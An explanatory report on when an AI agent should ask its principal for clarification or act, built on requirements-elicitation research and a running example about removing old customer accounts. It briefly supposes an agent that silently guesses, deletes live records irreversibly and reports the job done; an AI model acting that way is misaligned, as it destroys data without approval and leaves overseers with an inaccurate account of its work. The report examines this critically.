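# When an AI agent should ask before acting: what requirements elicitation research shows

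## What is being decided when an agent asks or acts?

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal. It may search files, write and run code, send email or change database records. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals give instructions in ordinary language, which often leaves open something the agent has to settle before it can finish. The agent can then ask the principal a clarifying question about what the instruction means or leaves out, or it can act on its best guess.

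Asking a question takes up the principal's time and may delay the work, while acting on a wrong guess can produce something nobody wanted or do irreversible damage. Software engineers had to choose between asking and guessing long before AI agents existed, because they have to learn what a customer wants from a program. They call this work requirements elicitation, and they have studied for decades how people do it and where it goes wrong.

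### The customer-accounts example

Suppose a company is moving its customer database to a new system. The manager in charge gives one instruction to an agent that can change the live database: "remove old customer accounts before the migration".

Two words in it are unclear. "Old" may mean that the customer has not used the account for two years or that the account is formally closed. "Remove" may mean archive, which takes the account out of the working database but keeps a copy that staff can restore, or delete, which destroys the record.

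The two readings of "old" pick out different accounts. An account that a customer last logged in to three years ago but never closed is removed if "old" means inactive and kept if it means closed. The reverse is true of an account that a customer used every week and closed last month. Accounts that were closed five years ago and have not been used since are old on either reading, so the agent could start on those without knowing which definition the manager had in mind.

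The two readings of "remove" differ in how easily a mistake can be corrected. Staff can delete an archived account later if the manager wanted it deleted, but they cannot archive an account that the agent has deleted unless someone kept a backup. Both words here have more than one meaning, but other instructions fail because they leave something out, such as what to do with a closed account that still has money in it.

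### Five courses open to the agent

The simplest option is for the agent to ask the manager, "Do you mean accounts inactive for two years or accounts that are closed, and should I archive or delete them?" One reply settles the meaning of both words, if the manager is there to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a person who supervises several agents and checks on them only occasionally. In the paper's example, one coding agent is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped to wait for the same person. In the paper's model, though, an agent with an open question can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

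The agent can also look the answer up. The company may have a written policy on how long it keeps customer records, or notes from its last migration. Wang and colleagues give similar cases: a purchasing agent may find a missing specification in earlier orders, and a coding agent may find the intended behaviour in a project's tests. Searching takes time and may turn up nothing. The database can show how many accounts have been idle for two years, so the agent need not ask the manager about that, but there may be no record of whether the manager wants those accounts removed. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) makes the same distinction in the prompt for its question-writing model, which tells the model to ask about what the user intends and not about data that the agent's tools can retrieve. Sometimes a search only partly answers the question. If the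 company's policy defines an old account as one idle for two years, the agent has a better-grounded guess, but it still does not know that the manager was thinking of the policy.

The agent's third option is to guess without saying so. It archives every account idle for two years and reports that the job is done. This is the quickest option for everyone if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the report reads the same, and the manager finds out when a customer complains or when closed accounts turn up in the new system. An agent that sees only one reading of "old" does the same thing without having weighed its options.

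The agent can instead act on a stated assumption, which is a guess that it reports so that the principal can correct it. For example, it archives the idle accounts and writes, "I took 'old' to mean no activity for two years. Tell me if you meant closed accounts, and I will restore these." OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, recommends this for minor uncertainties. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to list the ones in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. It considers it a mistake to ask which Rochester the user means without also giving an answer. But when a user asks for help writing a Valentine's card, it wants the model to ask questions first, because a generic card would not help the user.

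Stating an assumption helps only if the manager reads the message, notices any error and can still reverse the action, which is possible with archiving but not with deletion. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes later correction in its formal model. The assistant is initially unsure what the user intends and can learn from an answer before it acts or a correction afterwards. When correcting is easy, acting at once may be the better choice even if the assistant has doubts.

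Finally, the agent can show a draft. It prepares a list of the accounts it would archive and sends it to the manager without changing the database. The manager now judges a result instead of a definition, and may spot a large customer who buys only once every three years. A question about the meaning of "old" might never have revealed that error. However, the agent has more work to do before it gets a response, and the manager has more to read. Unlike a stated assumption, a draft reaches the manager before the live accounts change. *AM-Bench* (2026) advises people who delegate to agents to say whether they expect a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change, since these are different results.

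An agent can combine these courses. OpenAI allows its models any mixture of questions, stated assumptions and informed guesses, and suggests that a model may ask at once or only after it has gathered information and sketched some plans. It also wants the model to look for missing information in context and trusted sources before asking the user. The agent with the customer accounts might search for a policy, find none, archive the accounts that are old on both readings, and ask about the rest. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's document already contains nearly the whole range of choices, though OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update in August 2026.

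OpenAI suggests that an agent decide whether to ask or act by weighing the consequences of a wrong assumption against the user's time and the delay. Decision theorists can quantify the benefit of asking as the value of information, which is how much better they expect a decision to turn out if somebody answers the question first.

### Asking what the principal means and asking for authority

Suppose the manager answers, "Delete every account that has been idle for two years." The order is now clear, but the agent may still need to request permission, which means asking whether it may do something it already understands. The company may require a second signature before anyone destroys customer records, or may have given the agent access on the understanding that it would only archive them.

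An agent can also have permission to act without knowing exactly what to do. A manager can give it full authority over the customer database without making clear which accounts to remove. A single message can blur the two questions. If the agent writes "Shall I remove the old accounts now?" and the manager replies "yes", the agent has permission but has learned nothing about what "old" means, though both may well think they have settled the matter.

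OpenAI distinguishes the two when it calls for the user and model to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers, among other things, when the model must pause "for clarification or approval". One of its examples is much like the customer accounts. A user asks the model to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting promotional messages from the last six months. OpenAI wants the model to show the list of newsletters first and to offer to archive the messages instead of deleting them. There is little doubt about what the user meant by "deleting". The model is mostly asking the user to confirm a step that is hard to undo, and it uses a draft to do so.

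*AM-Bench* argues that the person who delegates a task should state which data sources an agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, because the agent cannot safely infer these limits from the goal. For instance, permission to read a report does not include permission to open the records it is based on or change the system that produced it.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, proposes two rules. An agent should get explicit approval from a responsible person before taking any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. When a question remains open and nobody is available to answer it, the agent should take only steps it can reverse. Under these rules, the agent would need the manager's approval for any deletion, even if the order was clear. If the manager were away and the meaning of "old" were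 still unsettled, the agent could at most archive.

The boundary is not always sharp. The same paper recommends that an agent refer its first refund of more than a thousand dollars to a person, even after it has handled thousands of refunds below one hundred dollars. The reason could be that a refund of that size exceeds the agent's authority, or that whoever wrote the refund policy never had such sums in mind. Only the second is a doubt about what the policy means. The distinction matters because research on misread instructions is relevant to when an agent should seek clarification, but much less so to how often it should seek approval.

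### Requirements elicitation and the analyst

The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to the accepted knowledge of software engineering, defines a software requirement, at its most basic, as a property that software must have to solve a real-world problem. One of its examples is "The balance of an account shall never be negative." Requirements elicitation is the work of finding such properties. Zowghi and Coulin (2005), in *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of the field's methods, emphasize that people elicit requirements rather than simply collect them, because part of what the customer needs becomes clear only during the conversation.

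The person who elicits requirements may be called a requirements engineer, systems analyst or business analyst, among other titles; this report uses "analyst" for all of them. Stakeholders are anyone who takes part in the project, can influence it or will be affected by it. The *SWEBOK Guide* distinguishes the clients who pay for the software from the customers who decide whether to put it into service and the users who work with it. Regulators, support staff and people who stand to lose if the project succeeds may also have a say. Even the one-line order about customer accounts has several stakeholders. The manager gave it, service staff may need the old records to answer complaints, and the account holders have an interest in what happens to their accounts.

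An analyst does more than ask questions and record answers. Zowghi and Coulin describe the analyst as a facilitator who keeps group discussion on the relevant issues, a mediator when stakeholders want incompatible things, and an author whose document may become part of a contract. The analyst often also has to represent the programmers and testers, whom the company has not yet assigned to the project.

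Requirements elicitation typically starts from an informal and incomplete statement of the project's purpose. The analyst studies the setting, identifies the people and other sources that could supply the missing details, gathers a first round of requirements, and then goes back to ask about gaps and contradictions. This takes several sessions and partly overlaps with building the software. In practice, Zowghi and Coulin write, it often stops because of limits on time and money, whether or not the requirements are complete.

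The *SWEBOK Guide* warns that stakeholders may struggle to describe their own tasks or may leave important things unsaid. Zowghi and Coulin add that people tend to skip whatever they do every day, because it seems too obvious to mention. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what the customer knows but does not pass on. Our manager may have used "old account" in one sense for ten years and not realize that it has another.

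Most of the agent's options have a counterpart among the analyst's methods. Asking corresponds to interviews, the most common technique. Looking things up corresponds to reading manuals, forms and the documentation of existing systems. Analysts also guess, in a method called introspection, by writing down what they believe the users want. Zowghi and Coulin think this works only for an analyst who knows the field and its goals very well and is also expert in the users' business processes, and they report that most analysts treat it as a starting point. A prototype, an early version built for stakeholders to react to, corresponds to a draft. Users can grow attached to the prototype they have seen and resist alternatives, a risk that a list of accounts probably doesn't carry. The survey has no separate entry for stated assumptions. The closest counterpart is perhaps agile development, in which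 a team starts building from a few lines on an index card and relies on a customer who is always available to fill in what is missing.

AI researchers have also drawn this comparison. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) cites requirements research from 1993 and 2003 as the model for its "elicitation agent", which reads a description of a programming task, identifies the choices it leaves open, asks up to a fixed number of questions and rewrites the description. Another model then turns the rewritten description into a formal specification. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent receives incomplete requirements and questions a client, played by a second language model that has the complete ones. The agent may inspect its materials while it asks questions but may not start building until the questions are over. It is in the same position as a requirements analyst, because it is going to build something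 for someone else and has to learn what that person wants from an incomplete description.

### Where the agent's position differs

An analyst's project runs for months, and the analyst commonly hands the requirements to other people to build from. An agent both works out the requirements and builds from them, and it may finish within minutes of reading the instruction. It often has no scheduled interview with its principal, who may not be looking at the screen. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details by itself while controlling its effects on the world. The agent may also be working on live systems. If an analyst misunderstands a word such as "old", the error stays in a document until somebody builds from it, but an agent with the same misunderstanding may already have changed the customer database.

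## What kinds of unclear instruction are there, and which go unnoticed?

An agent can ask what "old" means only if it realizes that the word might mean something other than what it first assumed. Most classifications of unclear wording don't cover whether the reader notices a second meaning, because requirements researchers designed them to describe faults in a text. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) instead classifies the ways a listener can misunderstand, which makes it easier to see which misunderstandings lead to a question.

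### What makes wording unclear

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook for people who write requirements and contracts, follows the traditional classification of ambiguity into four types. Vagueness counts as a separate but related problem. The examples in the table come from *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) and *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* (Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues).

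| Kind | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | A word has several meanings. | A "bank" may hold money or border a river. |
| Syntactic ambiguity | The grammar allows more than one structure. | "Show the weather for the next 24 hours" may ask for a forecast, or for a display of the current weather that stays on for a day. |
| Semantic ambiguity | The whole sentence has more than one meaning in its context. | "All sections have a hallway" may mean one shared hallway or one for each section. |
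| Pragmatic ambiguity | The meaning depends on the context of use. | "The roads predicted to freeze" is unclear if the document has already mentioned several sets of roads. |
| Vagueness | The meaning has no sharp boundary. | "Can I do adjustments later?" leaves open how much later. |

An ambiguous word has separate meanings to choose between, while a vague one requires the reader to pick a point on a continuous scale. The manager's word "old" is both. The agent has to decide whether the manager meant inactive accounts or closed ones and, if inactive, how many months of inactivity count.

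Researchers disagree about how to classify unclear requirements. Berry and colleagues treat the ambiguity in the hallway sentence as semantic, while Gervasi and colleagues would call it syntactic because it would disappear if English had parentheses. Others count vagueness and missing details as kinds of ambiguity. Researchers also disagree about when a requirement is ambiguous. Ferrari and colleagues contrast a 1998 IEEE standard, under which a requirement must have only one interpretation, with a more practical definition by Harwell and colleagues, which requires only that people with similar backgrounds read it the same way.

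A short sentence can contain several of these problems at once. Gervasi and colleagues analyze this example: "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month." The word "month" could mean 30 days, 31 days or the same date in the next month, and it's hard to say which date is a month after January 30. The deadline could apply to the notification alone or to the deletion as well. A programmer also would not know whether "send" means to print a letter or to make sure that somebody receives it, or whether the notification should go to the user or the user's manager. The sentence also leaves out what the notification should say, which is a problem of underspecification because there is no wording to interpret.

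To spot most ambiguities, a reader needs to know the project or its field as well as the language. In one requirements document, researchers found 4 ambiguities that any attentive reader could have noticed and 54 that only someone familiar with the project or its field would see. Kamsties and colleagues give the example "Generate a dial tone", which is clear to telephone engineers within one country but ambiguous in an international system, because national standards for dial tones conflict.

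### The water tank

Kamsties and colleagues borrow their most striking example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, who wrote about safety-critical software in nuclear power plants. A requirement for a tank with a constantly changing water level told the software to shut off the pumps if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". There are at least four ways to test for that. The software could take the level over the past four seconds and compare any of these with 100 metres:

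- the mean
- the median
- the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared levels
- the minimum

Suppose waves are passing through the tank and a sensor measures water levels of 108, 106, 99 and 107 metres. The mean is 105 metres, the median is 106.5 and the root mean square is about 105.1, so software that used any of these would shut off the pumps. Software that used the minimum, 99 metres, would leave them running. It would do so as long as the level at the sensor dipped below 100 metres at least once every four seconds, even if the water was dangerously high on average.

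The software engineers chose the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. Their choice fits the literal wording, since a level that "remains" above 100 metres never drops below it, which is what the minimum tests. Rereading the sentence more carefully would probably have made them more confident. To see the danger, they needed to think about waves, which the sentence does not mention. Kamsties and colleagues add that in many other branches of engineering the standard reading would be the root mean square, so a team with different training might have made a different choice, also without noticing.

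Berry and colleagues call it unrecognized or unconscious disambiguation when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind for the only one. If that meaning is wrong, the reader doesn't notice the mistake and sees nothing to ask about.

Telling people to look for ambiguity does little to prevent it. Some checklists for reviewing requirements include the question "is the requirement ambiguous?", which Kamsties and colleagues consider of little use because the main difficulty is that readers don't notice the ambiguity. Translating the requirement into a formal language doesn't reliably help either. Whoever translates it has to settle on one meaning, often without noticing, and can turn an ambiguous sentence into an "unambiguously wrong" formal one. A coding agent does a similar kind of translation when it turns an instruction into a program.

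Kamsties and colleagues tested better methods on students at two German universities. Spending four and a half hours in total, teams of three reviewers found 18 percent of the ambiguities in a document when they used a checklist of ambiguity types and a guided way of reading. They found 25 percent when the researchers adapted the method to the kind of system the document described. Students who translated a document into a specification language found only 9 percent. The researchers think the most effective method is to ask several people with different roles what a requirement means and compare their answers, but this takes too long for anything except a small set of requirements.

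### Ambiguity that does no harm

Readers can miss an ambiguity and still get the meaning right. In the experiment with specification languages, the students interpreted 72 percent of the ambiguities correctly. Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues (2001), who studied how well such languages expose defects, warn that unspoken assumptions are more likely to be wrong for more complex systems. They also found that people misinterpreted ambiguities more often than other kinds of defect.

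Chantree and colleagues introduced the idea of "innocuous" ambiguity, in which the wording has several possible readings but readers all take it the same way. In one of their examples, "vector-based inputs and outputs", the grammar allows for only the inputs to be vector-based, but people assume that the outputs are too.

Whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on who writes and reads it. According to Berry and colleagues, "I only saw one movie today" strictly means that the speaker saw the movie but did not hear it, perhaps on a flight without headphones. Two people will understand each other if both or neither of them know this strict meaning, but they may misunderstand each other if only one does.

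Readers can agree on a meaning and still be wrong, though. The software engineers in the water-tank case seem to have agreed on what the requirement meant. Ferrari and colleagues have a stricter test, which counts an ambiguity as harmless only if the analyst accepts the reading that the customer intended. This test is better but harder to apply, because someone has to find out what the customer intended.

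Gervasi and colleagues argue that ambiguity is not necessarily a defect. A customer may write "within a month" because any period of about that length will do. Leaving the detail open keeps the requirement short and gives the programmer some freedom. The result depends on whether the customer and the programmer each recognize the ambiguity. If both do, the programmer can add 30 days to today's date. If only the customer does, the programmer may build a full calendar with leap years and months of different lengths, which is correct but a waste of effort.

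The risk of a wrong result arises when the writer has not noticed the ambiguity. A reader who does notice it may assume that every meaning is acceptable, when the writer had only one in mind. If neither notices, the result is right only by luck. The scheme deliberately simplifies by assuming that people who recognize an ambiguity know all its possible meanings. A writer may also notice an ambiguity but leave it in because there was no time to decide.

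An agent also can't tell these cases apart by their wording, which is the same in each. Asking how many months counts as "old" would waste the manager's time if the manager left the word loose because any sensible cut-off would do, but it could prevent a serious mistake if the manager has a legal retention period in mind. Whether an instruction is ambiguous also depends on what the reader needs it for. Gervasi and colleagues point out that if all the readings of a requirement would cost the same to build, it is ambiguous to the programmer but not to the person who estimates the budget.

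### What an analyst notices in an interview

Ferrari and colleagues studied spoken ambiguity in 34 simulated interviews. Ferrari, who had researched how to detect ambiguity in written requirements, played the analyst in all of them. The customers were 11 experts in fields such as art history, agronomy and health care, and 7 software engineers. Each talked about one or more ideas for new software, with no fixed list of questions. Ferrari recorded the conversations, took notes and marked whatever seemed ambiguous. The researchers extracted 232 fragments of speech that he had found ambiguous, then discussed these fragments to develop their categories.

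They divide understanding into two steps. The analyst first forms an interpretation of what the customer said, and then considers whether it is acceptable, meaning that it fits with what he already believes. He compares it with four things: the goals of the system, the requirements he has heard so far, his knowledge of the customer's field, and the rough design he has in his head. If *k* is the meaning that the customer intended, then

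accessible(*k*) = interpretable(*k*) ∧ acceptable(*k*)

where ∧ means "and", and "accessible" means that the analyst has understood. The researchers write *k′* for any meaning that the customer did not intend. An analyst may be able to form or accept *k*, *k′*, both or neither, and the combinations give six categories.

| Category | Intended meaning (*k*) | Unintended meaning (*k′*) | What the analyst does |
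|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation unclarity | Cannot form it | Cannot form one | Asks |
| Acceptance unclarity | Forms it, but it does not fit | Cannot form one | Asks |
| Multiple understanding | Accepts it | Accepts it too | Asks which is right |
| Detected incorrect disambiguation | Does not reach it | Forms it, but it does not fit | Asks |
| Undetected incorrect disambiguation | Does not reach it | Accepts it | Carries on, wrongly |
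| Correct disambiguation | Accepts it | Forms it, but it does not fit | Carries on, rightly |

An art historian caused an interpretation unclarity by mentioning "the connoisseurship method", which the analyst had never heard of. A customer who wanted to know when the next bus would arrive also asked to see where the bus was. This caused an acceptance unclarity, because the analyst understood the words but couldn't see the point of the request. A customer who wanted a dashboard to show members of parliament what was going on in "specific areas" could plausibly have meant either regions or topics. In a fitness game, the analyst took "create" a character to mean choosing one at the start, but that seemed to serve no purpose in the game. He asked, and learned that the character would develop according to the player's training.

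In each of these cases, something felt wrong or incomplete to the analyst, who asked about it. With a customer who wanted an automatic baby swing, the analyst misunderstood without noticing. She said she wanted "something that can change", because her daughter relaxed when she felt some novelty in the movement. The analyst took this to mean that the swing should change its frequency, which seemed sensible, so he didn't ask. Later, when they were discussing the controls, the customer described a sequence of three movements in one direction and two in another. This didn't fit a swing that only changed frequency, and it turned out that she had meant the direction all along.

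The analyst discovered his misreading by accident. If the conversation had ended before they discussed the controls, he would have written down the wrong requirement and felt sure of it. The same thing happened with a customer who wanted to operate windscreen wipers by "tap control". The analyst pictured a driver tapping with a hand, until the customer said he did not want to use his hands. He meant making a tapping sound with his voice. An agent that receives a single line of instruction and then works alone will often get no later remark that corrects a misreading.

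Among the fragments from interviews with experts in other fields, 7 percent were misreadings that the analyst discovered only later, compared with 1 percent for software engineers. With the experts, he most often could not interpret what he heard at all (30 percent) or found that it clashed with his picture of their field (21 percent). With the software engineers, he more often had two acceptable readings (24 percent) or formed a wrong one and caught it immediately (15 percent). It seems plausible that people who share a background use fewer terms unfamiliar to each other, so more of their misunderstandings come from familiar words.

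The researchers warn against drawing general conclusions from these figures. They describe the work as a vision paper, not a rigorous empirical study. The same people conducted the interviews, invented the categories and sorted the fragments into them. The interviews with the experts were longer on average, which left more time for a hidden misreading to come out. Most of them also took place after the researchers had a first version of their categories, when the analyst was more alert to the problem. So the difference between 7 percent and 1 percent may mean that the analyst was better at discovering his misreadings rather than that he made more of them.

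The 232 fragments also leave out any misreading that the analyst never discovered. Nobody knows how many of these there were, and better methods of sorting could not recover them. The researchers also recorded no cases of correct disambiguation, because the conversation simply continues when the listener picks the right meaning, as it does when the listener picks a wrong meaning that fits.

### Tacit knowledge

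Customers never mention some of what an analyst needs to know. *Unknown Knowns: Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2011) lists several reasons why they do not pass on such tacit knowledge. They may withhold it because they see an advantage in doing so, not realize that it matters, be unable to put it into words, or not be aware that they know it.

This is a normal part of conversation, and mostly a helpful one. People can leave a great deal unsaid as long as they share an understanding of it, and Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, locate the problem in the cases where they do not. Ferrari and colleagues use a framework from the same line of research to distinguish four situations:

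- A *known known* is relevant information that the customer has successfully passed on.
- A *known unknown* is something that the customer has not said but that the analyst knows or suspects the customer could tell him. When an expert in public administration wanted software to monitor EU-funded projects, the analyst knew that there must be an existing monitoring process and could ask about it.
- An *unknown known* is tacit knowledge. The customer has it, but the analyst doesn't suspect that it exists. The art historian knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper and did not think this relevant. It came out when the analyst asked which digital format they were in.
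- An *unknown unknown* is something that neither of them knows or has thought of. In one interview about a smart elevator, customer and analyst discussed many safety features, but neither raised the question of whether the elevator would need certification.

An analyst can plan questions about known unknowns, but it is much harder to plan a question about something one doesn't suspect. Noticing an ambiguity can lead the analyst to ask a question that uncovers it. For example, the analyst asked about the position of the bus only because the request made no sense to him. The customer explained that he wanted to know whether a delay was due to distance or traffic, so that he could take another form of transport if the road was blocked. This was the real purpose of the system, which he had not mentioned before. Ferrari and colleagues call ambiguity a "conversational picklock" for this reason.

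Sometimes an analyst's question changes what the customer wants. A physician asked for software to help general practitioners identify skin diseases, and said that the main problem was unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. Later he complained about doctors who prescribed the wrong medicine. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then decided that referrals were not the main objective and that the software should mainly help doctors recognize when a condition might be severe. He could not have told the analyst this at the beginning, because he had not yet worked it out.

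The researchers judged that 91 percent of the ambiguities in interviews with software engineers, and 96 percent in those with other experts, revealed something new. With the engineers, most of this information concerned requirements that the customer had assumed were obvious (59 percent), and with the other experts, most of it was facts about their field (61 percent). The same caution applies to these numbers as to the others. The study also didn't compare these interviews with ones in which the analyst didn't raise the ambiguities, so some of this information might have emerged anyway.

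Asking a question may therefore give an agent useful information beyond the answer. If the agent asks whether "old" means inactive or closed, the manager may reply that the legal department has put some accounts on hold. An agent that notices both readings and picks the likelier one without asking will not learn about the holds.

An unnoticed misreading can turn something the customer has said into tacit knowledge. The mother had told the analyst that the swing should change. She thought he had understood, so she had no reason to say it again.

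### What is missing from an agent's instructions

People who test AI agents classify unclear instructions differently, focusing more on what a sentence omits than on how it can be read. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove parts of complete instructions for long computer tasks. They distinguish underspecified requests, which lack information the agent needs, from requests with several valid interpretations, each of which leads to a complete answer. They test only the underspecified requests.

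A study of how agents failed at 33 tasks in a simulated software company identified four kinds of information that matter. The *goal* is what the agent should produce and what counts as success. "Write the summary" leaves open what kind of summary, and for whom. A *constraint* is a rule or threshold, such as what "top" means in "List top customers". The *input* is the data, file or system to use, which is unclear in "Use the latest dataset". The *context* is the background knowledge the agent needs to interpret the request correctly. An agent told to "Send the report to the team" may not know which team, or whether to use email or chat.

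The order to remove old customer accounts could lack any of these. The agent may not know which of the company's databases to open (input), how long an account must have been idle (constraint), whether the manager also expects a list of the removed accounts (goal), or that staff there always say "remove" when they mean "archive" (context). These categories overlap with the older ones. For example, Pu and colleagues treat an undefined "top customer" as a missing constraint, but a requirements researcher could equally call it vague.

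The type of information missing doesn't determine how much harm the gap does, so the researchers measure the harm separately. They run an agent several times on each shortened instruction. They call the gap "outcome-critical" if the agent fails every time, "divergent" if it sometimes succeeds and the results differ, and "benign" if it always reaches the same successful result. This avoids having to guess in advance whether a missing detail matters, although the answer depends on the agent. A weaker agent may fail because of a gap that a well-informed one can fill by looking through the files.

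A benign gap resembles a harmless ambiguity, but researchers can check whether the agent got it right, only because they created the gap themselves and know what the original instruction said. The agent's work on the manager's order can't be checked this way, because nobody has a complete version of that order.

Pu and colleagues exclude another category from their benchmark, instructions that still seem complete after information is removed. For example, removing the age range from a request for every user aged 18 to 34 leaves "Find me all users", which is a complete instruction for a different task. An agent will always list every user, because it has no reason to think that anything is missing. When the researchers deleted information from office tasks, 18 of the 233 shortened instructions were of this kind. Leaving them out of a test of whether agents ask good questions is reasonable,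 since an agent could hardly know that it should ask. But principals do forget to mention things like age limits, and the agent then confidently does something they did not want, just as it does after an unnoticed misreading.

The way information is missing may also affect whether an agent notices. In one task, the original instruction gave the exact colour code for a spreadsheet header. The researchers either deleted the colour, so that the agent had to change the background without being told to what, or replaced it with "a specific shade of blue". Across the office tasks, the agent failed every time on 173 instructions when information was replaced with vague words, compared with 146 when it was deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague words often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while an obvious gap may prompt them to ask. The baby swing example fits this explanation,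 because "something that can change" gave the analyst just enough to form a picture. However, the comparison used a single model and counted failures without measuring the agent's uncertainty, so it doesn't establish that overconfidence caused them.

### Why "ask when unsure" is not enough

An agent that follows the natural rule of asking whenever it is unsure what the principal means will not ask when it forms a single wrong interpretation that fits everything it knows. In the terms Ferrari and colleagues use, it will ask when it can form no interpretation, when the one it forms does not fit, or when more than one fits. Having it ask even when it has only slight doubts will produce more questions about the ambiguities it has noticed, but will not catch a misreading that raises no doubt.

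An agent could adapt the method that Kamsties and colleagues recommend for documents, which is to compare several independent interpretations. It would interpret the same instruction several times and ask the user for clarification if the interpretations differed. This should catch some misreadings that a single attempt would miss. But the method depends on readers with different backgrounds, and repeated runs of one model have the same background. Four software engineers from the same team might likewise have agreed about the water tank. In the "Find me all users" case, every run produces the same wrong interpretation, so the agent would not ask.

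Another option is for the agent to state its assumption or show a draft, even when it has no doubts about its interpretation. Ferrari and colleagues detected some of their own misreadings by rephrasing what the customer had said. If the analyst had said, "So the swing should speed up and slow down," the mother could have corrected him at once. This approach relies on the person who knows what was meant to notice the error. A plant operator who read that the pumps would stop "when the minimum level over four seconds exceeds 100 metres" might well have approved it, unless they happened to think of the waves.

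## How often does an unclear requirement do real damage?

The misreading at the water tank could have been disastrous, but a single case doesn't show how often ambiguous requirements harm a project. Many researchers have assumed that such harm is common. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) report in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* that only 18 percent of a sample of publications on requirements quality had measured whether the defects they described had any effect. The few researchers who looked for the effects of ambiguity in real projects found surprisingly little damage.

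### A failed project with an ambiguous specification

De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a data-processing system that took 80 people more than 40,000 hours to build, instead of the estimated 10,000. The project failed in May 2009, after an independent test team found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor believed the ambiguous specification had caused many of them.

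The researchers first checked how ambiguous the specification was. They took a sample of 102 of its 279 requirements and tested it in three ways:

- Three experienced professionals who didn't know the project each wrote down what they thought every requirement meant, and then met to compare their answers. They disagreed about 66 of the 102.
- Two reviewers went through the sample with a checklist of ambiguity types. They found at least one type in 82 requirements, most often vagueness.
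- A program that analyses the grammar of Dutch, the language of the specification, found more than one possible structure in 94 requirements. It failed to analyse seven others, which left one requirement with a single structure.

To find the causes, the researchers then analysed 40 of the 109 blocking or urgent issues that concerned the requirements. Five had looked like cases of ambiguity on a first reading, and they picked the other 35 at random. They attributed an issue to ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers had rejected it because of another valid reading, and clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement.

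Only one issue met these conditions. The specification asked for batch programs to finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers thought they took too long. Other disputes had different causes. For example, the testers complained that they could not control the application by keyboard, which the specification required. Both sides understood this requirement the same way, but the testers hadn't found the keyboard controls the developers had built.

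The only ambiguity that caused an issue led one engineer to spend about 550 hours making the batch programs faster, which accounts for roughly 2 percent of the budget overrun. The project had budgeted 180 hours, about a third as many, for all the workshops in which the developers and the customer clarified the requirements. Some of the 550 hours would probably have been necessary under any definition of "reasonable", though, and even after the work it was unclear what speed the customer would accept.

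The contractor admitted error in 27 of the 40 issues. Some of these errors could in principle have come from misread requirements without anyone noticing. If a developer misreads a requirement and accepts the correction when a tester complains, the record looks the same as for an ordinary mistake. De Bruijn and Dekkers examined 13 of the 27 more closely and found no such misreadings.

They did find that nine of the 13 had no requirement behind them. The testers had asked for something the specification didn't mention, and the contractor had agreed it was reasonable. Five other issues concerned missing requirements, and another was a request for a new feature. So at least 15 of the 40 issues were about something the specification left out, compared with one about something it said ambiguously. Many of the 15 may have been minor, since the customer had deliberately left the contractor a lot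 of freedom in the design. Still, concluding from this study that unclear instructions are harmless requires a definition of ambiguity that excludes missing information.

### Searching for ambiguities that nobody noticed

Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, reached a similar conclusion from a successful project that had 205 requirements and was tested continually. Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, reports that Philippo's team attributed only three of the 100 defects they examined to ambiguity and estimated that all three were cheap to repair.

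Ribeiro objects that both studies relied on random samples, which can easily miss a rare but expensive ambiguity. The objection has some merit, because if one of the 104 issues that De Bruijn and Dekkers had not singled out came from a costly ambiguity, their random sample of 35 of those issues had about a two in three chance of missing it.

Ribeiro therefore looked for ambiguities that readers tend not to notice, in three specifications from one company, totaling 277 pages. One type depends on where the writer puts "only". Another involves plurals, which can leave it unclear whether a rule applies to each item separately or to all of them together. A third involves words such as "it" and "this" when they could refer to more than one thing. She checked about 3,000 occurrences of words that can signal these problems. She set aside cases that the context resolved and those that the team had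 already discussed in comments in the document. This left 18 ambiguities, about one every 15 pages. Eleven involved words like "this", six involved plurals and one involved "only".

She ranked the 18 by how much damage they could do and took them to the chief requirements engineer of each project. The engineers had little time, so they discussed only four. In one, "this" had five possible meanings, which affected how the programmers should implement a process. In another, a plural affected the maximum size of a data structure. None of the engineers had noticed the ambiguities, but they reported that in all four cases the whole team had understood the requirement the same way, and they knew of no harm.

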